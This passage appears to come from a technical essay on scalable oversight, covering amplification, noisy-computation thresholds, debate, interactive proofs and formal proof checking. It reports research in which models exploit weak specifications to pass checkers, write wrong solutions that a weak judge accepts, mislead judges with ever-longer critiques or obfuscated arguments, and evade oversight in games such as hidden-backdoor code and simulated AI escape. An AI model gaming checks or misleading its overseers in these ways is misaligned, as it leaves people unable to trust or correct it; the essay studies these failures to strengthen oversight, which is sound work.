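Splitting questions isn't enough if the material is too long for anyone to read. Nobody could tell the first worker everything in a list of a million items, for example. Ought uses pointers, which are labels that stand for pieces of data. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on unopened. Someone who has to summarise a book might open the first few sentences and hand a pointer to the rest to someone else. Pointers give the group an external memory much larger than any one member's memory.

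With this memory the group is computationally universal, meaning that enough workers can carry out any computation a computer can. Ought's argument uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a position on the tape, a state and a short table of rules. At each step it reads the symbol in the current cell and looks up the rule for that symbol and state. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A worker can do one such step in well under 15 minutes and pass the tape on as a pointer. Some Turing machines can run any program written on their tape, so workers who can follow the table could together run a chess engine without knowing the rules of chess.

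This requires very little of the base evaluator, who only has to apply a rule correctly to each input and leave the result where the next worker can find it. But somebody must also supply the program. Universality guarantees that a suitable series of steps exists for every computable answer, but it doesn't provide a way to find the steps or limit how many there are. Ought also worries that a long series of small steps could go wrong in a way nobody is in a position to see, even if no single worker's step looks like a mistake.

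Dividing a question into steps is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the workers' rules need not contain any information about the answer. Take a permutation of 64 items, a list that says where each item moves, and ask where item 17 ends up after 50 applications. The answer is one of 64 items, so it holds at most 6 bits of information. The list takes about 296 bits to specify and fully determines the answer. A human contributes the rule "to apply it 2k times, apply it k times, then k times again", plus one extra application for odd numbers. This rule was the same before anyone chose the permutation, so it contains zero bits about this answer. The tree of workers finds the answer by applying the rule repeatedly to the list given in the question.

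Steps that involve preferences may need information that isn't in the material being judged. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system, which a person could split into usefulness, cost and risks. Somebody must then decide how much money it is worth spending to avoid a given delay. The design documents don't settle this, so the people who combine the answers have to supply the information, and a larger tree doesn't add any.

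### The first experiment with amplification

Christiano and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on five tasks for which they could compute the right answers. A hand-written algorithm H took the human's place. The model in training, X, started out answering at random, and four processes ran at once:

1. H split up questions with help from X, and the researchers recorded each of its decisions.
2. A second model, H′, learned to predict those decisions.
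3. H′ and X together answered a large number of new questions.
4. X trained on these answers.

X first learned to answer the questions that H could answer without help. Those answers let H handle slightly harder questions, which X then learned to answer too. H could also ask certain basic questions about the material, such as where the permutation sends a single item, and always received the correct reply. Apart from these replies, X never trained on correct answers from outside.

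| Task | Typical question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications? | 7,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
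| Shortest path | How far is it from one point of a network to another? | 24,000 |

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, so X saved a great deal of expert effort, though it used about twice as much computation per question.

The shortest-path rule hardly splits the question at all. H asks X for the first step on the route, gets an alternative from X or picks a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever is nearer the destination. This is enough to turn random guesses into good routes over many rounds. A split need not be efficient, as long as it produces a little better answer than X would have given alone.

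The experiment shows that a model can go well beyond what its base can do in one step, with no outside measure of a good answer. But Christiano and colleagues write that their results do not show whether humans can break interesting real tasks into steps, since H was a program that never made a mistake. They also had to ensure the training questions covered every subquestion H might ask.

### Recent experiments

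Later work used language models that can already do the small steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time, working alone, could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. The paper's system gave each move to a separate call of a fairly small model and completed more than a million steps without an error.

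Splitting alone couldn't have achieved this, because a model that errs on 1% of steps typically fails after about a hundred. The system therefore sampled answers to each step until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes gives only about a 34% chance of getting through all the moves, while a lead of four gives a 99% chance.

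The researchers defined the steps in advance, and an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, so the experiment provides evidence about carrying out a long plan but little about finding one. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) studied a case where the model had to divide the problem itself. It had to prove programs correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The system broke a proof into smaller claims, tried to prove each one, and used Lean's error messages to repair or revise what failed. With the same underlying model, the pass rate on a pilot set rose from 46.2% with direct repair to 69.2%. On a larger set, splitting whole tasks and revising the proofs solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks. Results on proofs from a real cryptographic library were weak.

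Decomposition doesn't account for all of these gains, because the full system also had better feedback and a separate reviser. It also relied on a checker that, unlike a human base evaluator, doesn't get tired or overlook gaps. Even a perfect check of the steps doesn't show that the top-level claim is the right one. When Tan trained models on a similar task in another verification language, the models learned to exploit weak specifications and passed the checker without solving the intended problem.

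### Expertise that may not divide into steps

Experts often can't say how they reach their conclusions. Alex Zhu raised this objection in the forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, using the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who recorded nearly 3,900 results and credited his insight to a goddess. Christiano had hoped that HCH, with a modestly larger budget, could "epistemically dominate" any computation, including an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. This means roughly that HCH would have all the knowledge in the computation and so could supervise it. Zhu saw no reason why explicit verbal steps should reproduce such intuitions, but accepted that they are adequate for verifying the results.

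Zhu's main example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house, x, have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction that gives the solutions for streets of every length. When asked how, he said that the minute he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction.

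One reply to Zhu argues that such stories exaggerate the flash of insight, because an experienced mathematician would quickly recognise a standard equation. The steps are short. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Writing m for 2n + 1 and y for 2x turns this into

m² − 2y² = 1

which is a case of Pell's equation, and continued fractions are the standard way to solve it. From any solution (m, y), the pair (3m + 4y, 2m + 3y) is another. Starting from (3, 2), this gives (17, 12), (99, 70) and (577, 408). The last means n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the range. The reply also cites the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes that Ramanujan worked out every one. Even the famous remark that 1,729 is the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two ways came from an earlier notebook entry.

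This is good evidence that the answer divides into steps once somebody has found it, but weaker evidence that HCH would find those steps. The reply attributes quick recognition to hundreds or thousands of hours in one area of mathematics, and each worker has 15 minutes. HCH can sometimes search instead. Here n has only 451 possible values, and a worker can test each one by checking whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. But the number of candidates can double with each extra yes/no choice, like the rows of a truth table, and when there are too many to test, somebody has to know which ones to try.

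So the objection is mostly about how much work is required. Another commenter made this point about supervision: to understand an opaque theorem-prover, HCH might have to reverse-engineer it, and the work could grow much faster than the size of the computation. A later reply suggested the weaker aim of treating any computation HCH can't understand within its budget as problematic. This would be safer, but the supervisor would reject some good computations.

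Zhu's concession about verification matters more for evaluators, who usually have to judge an answer that somebody else found. The concession helps most when the answer comes with a proof or something like one. An experienced reader may suspect that a drug trial is invented but have no evidence to cite. HCH could still weigh this reader's suspicions by how often earlier ones were right, but only for the kinds of claim that somebody eventually checks.

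### Noise at every step

Even when a question divides neatly, each step may lose information. The ordinary data processing inequality says only that information can't grow. A strong data processing inequality also says how much must disappear. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives the general form:

information after the step ≤ c × information before the step

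where c depends on the noise and is less than 1. For a yes/no answer that flips with probability ε, c is (1 − 2ε)², the factor that limited the line of imperfect copies in the earlier example.

The square arises because the information in a faint signal is proportional to the square of the signal's strength. An answer that is right with probability (1 + β)/2, where β is small, carries about 0.72β² bits. The noise reduces β to (1 − 2ε)β, which multiplies the information by (1 − 2ε)². Stronger signals lose a larger share of their information.

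The mathematician John von Neumann worked on this problem before computers had reliable parts. His *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) describes a memory that passes one bit round a loop and flips it with probability ε on each pass. If ε is 1%, the bit is right only 57% of the time after a hundred passes. He thought the main danger in a long computation was that its output would become as likely to be wrong as right.

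His repair was redundancy. Run the computation three times and feed the three results to a component that outputs the majority. If each result is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the majority component itself fails with probability ε, the new error rate is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε at 8%, repeated use of this step holds the error rate at about 10%, however long the chain is. With ε at one-sixth or more, the vote adds as much error as it removes, and the error rate drifts towards 50%. In the earlier example, a majority of three judges who were each wrong 20% of the time was wrong 10.4% of the time. But if a fourth person with the same 20% error rate has to report the majority, the result is wrong 26.2% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

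Von Neumann's first complete construction needed an error rate below 0.73% and roughly tripled in size with each extra layer, which he called impractical. He then proposed carrying every message on a large bundle of lines. After each operation, a layer of majority components brings the lines in the bundle back to near-agreement. With enough lines, the designer can make the chance of the whole system failing as small as they like.

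### The noise threshold

Half a century later, Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, used the strong inequality to limit how much noise any such design can tolerate. A fact that passes through d noisy steps contributes at most c^d bits to the final answer by that route. The same fact can travel by several routes, and the total is at most the sum over all of them. If each step combines k earlier answers, there are at most k^d routes of length d, so the inputs together contribute at most (ck)^d bits. When ck is greater than 1, extra routes can make up for the loss. When it is 1 or less they can't, and on questions that depend on more and more facts the final answer approaches a coin toss. Reliable computation therefore requires (1 − 2ε)² > 1/k, or

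ε < ½(1 − 1/√k)

Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, restate this limit and define reliable computation as a fixed bias towards the right output on every input. For steps that combine two answers, the limit is (1 − 1/√2)/2, or 14.6%.

The 80% human's error rate is well over the threshold, with c = 0.36 and ck = 0.72. A tree ten levels deep, with two subquestions per person, has 1,024 facts at the bottom. If the answer depends on just one of those facts, at most 0.36¹⁰ (about 0.00004) bits of information about it reach the top, and the final answer is right at most 50.4% of the time.

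Staying below the limit is necessary but may not be enough. Yang (2024), in *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*, notes that the exact threshold for general circuits is unknown for every k. Researchers know more about formulas, which are circuits where each result goes to only one later step. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found a threshold of (3 − √7)/4, or 8.856%, for one kind of two-input component, and Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other two-input components do better. A tree of questions is a formula if each answer goes only to the person who asked, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Evans and Schulman found the exact thresholds for formulas with odd k:

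| Answers combined per step | Limit for any circuit | Exact threshold for formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 23.3% |
| 9 | 33.3% | 29.7% |

By these figures, the human who is right 80% of the time could be part of a reliable tree if each step combined five yes/no answers, provided that combining five is no more error-prone than combining two. Even below the threshold, noise means the tree must be deeper. At 5% error and two answers per step, Sun's version of the theorem implies that a large tree must be about 1.4 times as deep as a noiseless one.

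Independent noise is less of a problem in real evaluation chains than the thresholds suggest, for two reasons. First, people can decline to answer. Someone who leaves 20% of steps blank passes on up to 80% of the information, while someone who gets 20% wrong passes on at most 36%. Meyerson and colleagues used the same idea when they discarded badly formatted or overlong answers and sampled again. Second, and more importantly, the thresholds assume that every component is noisy, including those that count the votes, but a computer counts votes almost perfectly. If the errors of a human who is right 80% of the time were independent, waiting until one answer led by ten votes would take about 17 votes per step on average and reduce the error rate per step to one in a million.

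### Why human errors break the assumption

That calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is rarely true of human judgments. Von Neumann assumed independence for simplicity, but wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the network. The assumption is especially doubtful in HCH, because the workers are copies of one person. If that person believes that statistically significant results are always important, every copy will approve the same bad inference, so a vote among them won't correct it.

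Voting can even make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a step is misleading, and the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time. Under Meyerson and colleagues' rule with a required lead of four votes, the right answer wins just 16% of the time. They state the condition that no wrong answer may be more likely than the right one at any step. The moves in the Towers of Hanoi are all alike, so a model that handles one well probably handles the rest. The steps in judging a forty-page report vary far more. If 1% of them involve a shared misconception, a tree of a thousand steps contains about ten that voting among the copies can't fix.

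The noisy-circuit theorems don't cover errors like these, because a consistent mistake doesn't necessarily destroy any information. Anyone who knew about the misconception could reverse the affected answers, as with the rater who favoured long answers. The tree gets the answer wrong because none of the copies can identify which answers to reverse.

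## Judging answers from a stronger source that may mislead

Copies of one person can't correct a misconception they all share. A stronger model might be able to, but it might also introduce its own mistakes, and training on human approval may have made it better at sounding right than at being right. Anyone who wants its help therefore needs ways to use its answers without trusting the model.

### Certificates

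A certificate is evidence that lets a judge check an answer quickly, no matter who supplies the evidence. The factors of a large number are a certificate that it isn't prime, and a pair of clashing entries is a certificate that a conference schedule has a conflict. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every yes answer has a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. Irving and colleagues compare NP to training a model on human ratings, where the person can't produce a good answer but can recognise one.

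The claim that the schedule has no conflicts is harder to certify, because no single pair of entries establishes it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers an organiser who picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it. If there is a conflict, this exposes it with probability at least 1/J. But with 200 requirements and one conflict, the organiser would need about 600 random checks to be 95% sure of finding it, three times as many as checking every requirement once. Random checks save effort only if a false claim fails many of them.

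A weaker checker can verify some claims from a stronger source without trusting it. Suppose a model multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each 1,000 by 1,000, and claims that the product is C. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. In Rūsiņš Freivalds's method, the checker picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million multiplications. If any entry of C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong table passes five checks, each with a new random list, at most 1 time in 32.

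Zhang and colleagues also allow for human checkers who make mistakes. In their protocol, the person rejects a claim at the first failed check, so a true claim is more likely to fail a longer review. Someone who gets 2% of checks wrong would accept a correct table 90% of the time with five checks, but only 36% with fifty.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, the judge can ask questions. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince the judge, a weak verifier, that a claim is true, and the verifier chooses some of its questions at random. An honest prover should succeed if the claim is true, but no prover, however clever, should have more than a small probability of succeeding if it is false.

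A judge can learn something she can't see for herself from someone who may be lying, if he has to answer without seeing her coin toss. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look the same to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

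The best-known theorem about these proofs is IP = PSPACE, which means that two sets of questions are the same. IP is the set that a prover can settle for a verifier who has polynomial time. PSPACE is the set that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A computer could try every possible game by reusing the same memory, but on a large board it would never finish in practice. A powerful enough prover could still convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer.

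The proof of the theorem turns the computation into polynomials, expressions such as x² + 3x, so that a single false step causes errors almost everywhere the verifier might look. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree on at most ten values of x. If the prover supplies a wrong polynomial and the verifier tests it at a value picked at random from a million, the verifier catches the error at least 99.999% of the time.

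This requires writing the whole computation as mathematics, but evaluations often depend on things that nobody can write that way. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of checking every passage of a long legal contract, where human judgment determines what is correct. The paper treats human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers questions without revealing how it works. The standard interactive proofs don't extend to computations that consult an oracle, and no efficient method can cover all of them, because if the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check every one.

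### A dispute over 1,024 numbers

Irving and colleagues solve this by adding a second prover who argues for the opposite answer. Suppose a judge has a list of 1,024 numbers but time for only about ten additions. Alice claims the total is 50,312, and Bob claims it is 50,212.

Alice must now give a total for each half of the list. She gives 25,100 and 25,212, and the judge checks that these add up to 50,312. Bob accepts the first figure and disputes the second. Alice then splits the disputed half in two and gives a total for each part, and Bob again picks the part he thinks is wrong. The dispute shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds to one. Alice claims the 700th number is 147, and Bob claims it is 47. The judge looks at the list, sees 47 and declares Bob the winner.

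If Alice's total is false and her two smaller totals add up to it, at least one of the smaller totals is also false, so Bob always has a false claim to dispute. If her total is true, she can give true figures at every step, and Bob ends up disputing a number the judge can see. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of 1,023 additions.

The number that the judge looks up is, by itself, almost no evidence about the total. It is useful because Bob wanted to win and would have led the judge to a mistake if there had been one. If Alice and Bob had agreed on a false total, the judge would have had no reason to doubt it. The method works just as well when the numbers come from an oracle, such as 1,024 human ratings, because the judge needs only one of them.

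Halving works even when the list is far too long to write down. Irving and colleagues use it to settle how many primes there are below a very large number. If that number is 2¹⁰⁰, there are about 10³⁰ candidates, but after 100 rounds the judge only has to decide whether one number is prime. They prove more generally that, with optimal play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge.

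Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little of a debate the judge has to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, the other points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 33 bits for a billion steps. If the answer depends on n separate facts, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. A person who contributes a few bits per question may therefore be able to supervise a very long computation.

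These theorems assume that one debater is honest, or at least has a reason to expose the other, and can find the false step. They also assume that the judge is right about the last step. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they accept that only experiments can show where this is true. Their theorem also gives the debaters unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the debater with the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited time, but the debaters must write out the complete argument in steps that a human can judge.

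### When no source is honest

Chen and colleagues do without the honest debater when the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The sum of 1,024 numbers isn't robust, because changing any number changes the total. But suppose the question is whether most of a contract's 1,000 passages are acceptable, and 600 are not. A prover who claims that most are acceptable has to misreport at least 101 passages, and a judge who checks 30 at random will miss all the lies only about 4% of the time.

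This works only if the prover commits to all of its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, achieve this by letting the judge control the computer that runs the AI model. The judge saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model answers each question without knowing about the others, so it can't adjust its answers to fit together.

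Guan and colleagues tested this on robust computations that consulted an oracle up to 67 million times. The verifier needed to consult the oracle a median of about 76 times. It was faster than doing the computation directly only when the computation consulted the oracle more than about seven million times, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

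### Computation or facts

A stronger source can do computation on material the judge already has, or it can supply facts the judge lacks. In the dispute over the sum, the judge had the whole list, so the debaters supplied only computation. The colour-blind judge lacked a fact that he could not have worked out by thinking. Computation can improve a chain while leaving it closed, but adding new facts makes it an open chain.

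Most of the early evidence for debate comes from experiments in which the judge lacked facts. In Irving and colleagues' experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters argued for different digits by revealing pixels of an image that the judge couldn't see. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them.

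In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did something similar with language. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for rival answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story, but the debaters could quote it, and a program checked each quotation against the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

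| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments from several drafts, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. This suggests that persuasive skill helps judges find the right answer when both sides have it. But the verified quotations gave the judges information about the story that they couldn't have worked out on their own. A model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time.

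Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated the two kinds of help more clearly by testing model judges on nine tasks. In three tasks the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped every judge except the weakest on these tasks, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves. In the other tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Of two judges that were moderately weaker than the debaters, one improved with debate and the other showed no clear change, while the weakest judge did better without it. So in 2024 there was good evidence that debate could pass on facts, but little that it could pass on computation.

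Later experiments with nothing hidden from the judge have been more favourable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had one model solve a programming or logic puzzle, another criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with the solver's defence alone. The score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and most of the gain came from rejecting incorrect ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. With only five pairings, it is hard to know whether these two conditions explain the difference. Further rounds of rebuttal produced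 no measurable improvement.

The models in the 2024 experiments had not been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Each problem contained the information needed to answer it, so the judge had lacked only computation. But without a word limit, the critic also learned to mislead the judge. It wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers imposed a limit.

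Debate can also help people judge subjects they know little about. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people to judge claims about obscure scientific and technological developments, and arranged that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than tossing a coin, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance.

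### Judges who already have an opinion

In many of these experiments, a single adviser was wrong half the time, so a judge gained nothing by always agreeing. In practice, people usually know that a model is right more often than not. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation with 192 participants and a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. A participant who always accepted its answer would be right 75% of the time, so an oversight method is useful only if it does better than that.

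None of the methods tested improved people's results overall, although reading arguments for both answers before talking to the model helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The people working with the model may have succeeded partly because they answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy combines what the person and the model know without requiring anyone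 to evaluate an argument, but it becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

Confirmation bias doesn't limit the information in the evidence. If a participant reads a page that contradicts the model and becomes more confident in the model anyway, they have received the relevant information and misused it. A less biased judge could do better with the same pages.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

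In the dispute over the sum, Bob could find Alice's mistake by adding up the numbers himself. A dishonest debater can avoid being caught this way by making an argument whose flaw is too hard for anyone to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with prime numbers.

Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is itself prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into five ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these five claims is false, because fast tests can detect a composite number without finding its factors. But he has to choose which claim to dispute, and he can't find the factor in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he has a one in five chance of choosing correctly. Alice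 can then split the range he chose into five and repeat the process, and after three rounds the chance that he has chosen correctly every time is 1 in 125. As in the school factoring contest, Bob has the information he needs but not enough computation to use it. Arguments like Alice's also arose unplanned in debate experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, prover-estimator debate, doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further, and she earns points only if she correctly claims that Bob's probability is too high or too low. This keeps her from benefiting from a flaw she can't find. In the example, Bob can give each range an 80% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is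 either, so the subclaim she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is wrong by only 20 percentage points. If she uses the same trick at the next level, his estimate is wrong by at most about four.

Bob can provably keep a dishonest Alice's average winnings low by using somewhat more computation than she does. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to be small.

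An honest Alice also needs a chance to win, and for this her argument must be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability of ρε of changing. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are. In a chain of reasoning that needs every step to be right, ρ equals the number of steps. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, and the version of July 2026 corrects it with a new definition of stability.)

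The protocol rejects a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake. A more practical concern is that the reward may be too small for training to detect. The honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ at 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096.

### Chains of overseers

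If a chain of evaluation relies on several overseers in turn, every one of them has to succeed. If each of three steps independently works 80% of the time, all three work 51% of the time. Engels used this reasoning to estimate how well nested oversight would work, based on games between language models of different abilities in which one model tried to evade oversight and the other tried to stop it.

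The estimates use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point advantage gives a player ten-to-one odds of winning. The table gives the estimated success of nested oversight when the final model's general capability is 400 points above the first overseer's, using the number of steps that works best.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
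| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

All four rates fall further as the final model gets stronger. Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but weren't noticeably better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained much more from general ability than the overseer did, mostly because stronger attackers produced working flaws more often, though those flaws were no harder to spot.

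These numbers come from simplified games and from straight lines fitted to the results of particular models, so they are rough estimates of skill, not limits on information. In Backdoor Code, the overseer can read the entire program, and better tools or more time could help it find the flaw. In Mafia, the other players do lack a fact, the killer's identity, but the 13.5% isn't calculated from how much the conversation reveals about it, and more observant players could do better with the same conversation.

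### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, people can avoid relying on either a persuasive debater or a fallible judge by having a proof assistant such as Lean check the proof. The core of the checking program is small enough for experts to inspect. A formal proof is therefore a certificate that people can check without trusting or understanding its author. If a model wrote a proof hundreds of thousands of lines long that no mathematician could follow, the checker would still detect a missing step.

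As with Tan's program proofs, people still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for systems that translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. Small conventions can change what a statement means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean therefore correctly accepts a proof that some natural number n satisfies n − 1 = n, since 0 does, but most readers would misunderstand what the proof shows.

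People can test a formal statement by working out some of its consequences. If the definition of "prime" in a long proof makes 1 a prime number, the definition is wrong, and the theorem may not be about primes. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so checking them takes far less effort. But the question its readers wanted answered isn't in the formal text, so no checker can compare the two unless somebody supplies the question.

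## Information that reaches a chain from beyond a single human judgment

When someone specifies which question a proof was meant to answer, a chain of evaluators gains information that no amount of checking could have produced. Experiments, documents and other people can also add information. The data processing inequality still holds, but the limit it places on the chain's information is higher.

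### The bound for an open chain

Li and colleagues derive the new ceiling in three steps. Let X be the target, D the base evaluator's judgments and S a signal from outside, such as the result of an experiment. A later evaluator Z learns from D and S, with the help of some randomness R that has nothing to do with the target:

Z = f(D, S, R)

Everything Z has about X came through D and S together, so X → (D, S) → Z is a Markov chain, and

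I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D,S)

The chain rule then splits the right-hand side in two:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

I(X;D) is the earlier limit for a closed chain, and I(X;S|D) is the information about X that the signal S adds to the judgments D. If the second term is zero, the chain has the same limit as a closed one, however much material S contains.

What a signal adds can be less than it would be worth alone. Suppose S is the verdict of another person who is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the first person's. Alone, her verdict would supply 0.278 bits. To someone who already has the first verdict it adds only 0.182 bits, because the two people partly know the same things. (Her verdict doesn't make the best guess right more often, either. When the two agree they are right 94% of the time, and when they disagree the odds are even, which averages out at 80%. The gain is in knowing which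 answers to trust.)

A signal can also add more information when combined with others than it does alone, as with the list of coin tosses that unscrambled the ratings. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a harder case with three fair coins, where the target is whether the number of heads is odd. Seeing one or two of the coins reveals nothing about the answer, but seeing all three settles it. A developer who tests sources only singly or in pairs could therefore dismiss three that together determine the answer.

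For a chain that runs in rounds, Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each round:

I(X;Z at round t+1) ≤ I(X;Z at round t) + I(X;S|Z at round t)

The signal must therefore contain information that the current evaluator doesn't already have. A reference book, for example, raises the ceiling only the first time the evaluator reads it.

### Where outside information comes from

An experiment is the clearest source of such information. In the earlier example, existing data put a drug's chance of success at 70%, and only the trial could remove the remaining 0.88 bits of uncertainty.

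Documents help if their contents depend on the target. An official register could show whether the drug trial described in a report took place. But if a company willing to invent a trial also wrote the register entry, the entry would read the same whether or not the trial took place, so it would add no information.

Running a program can supply either facts or computation. If the program's text and input determine its output, running it only saves the evaluator from tracing each step. If the program queries a live database or measures a machine's temperature, its output contains facts that no one could have worked out from the code.

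Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict a huge body of text, brings information from beyond a single human judgment into a chain from the first link. It is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone collects a rating.

### Does a proof checker add information?

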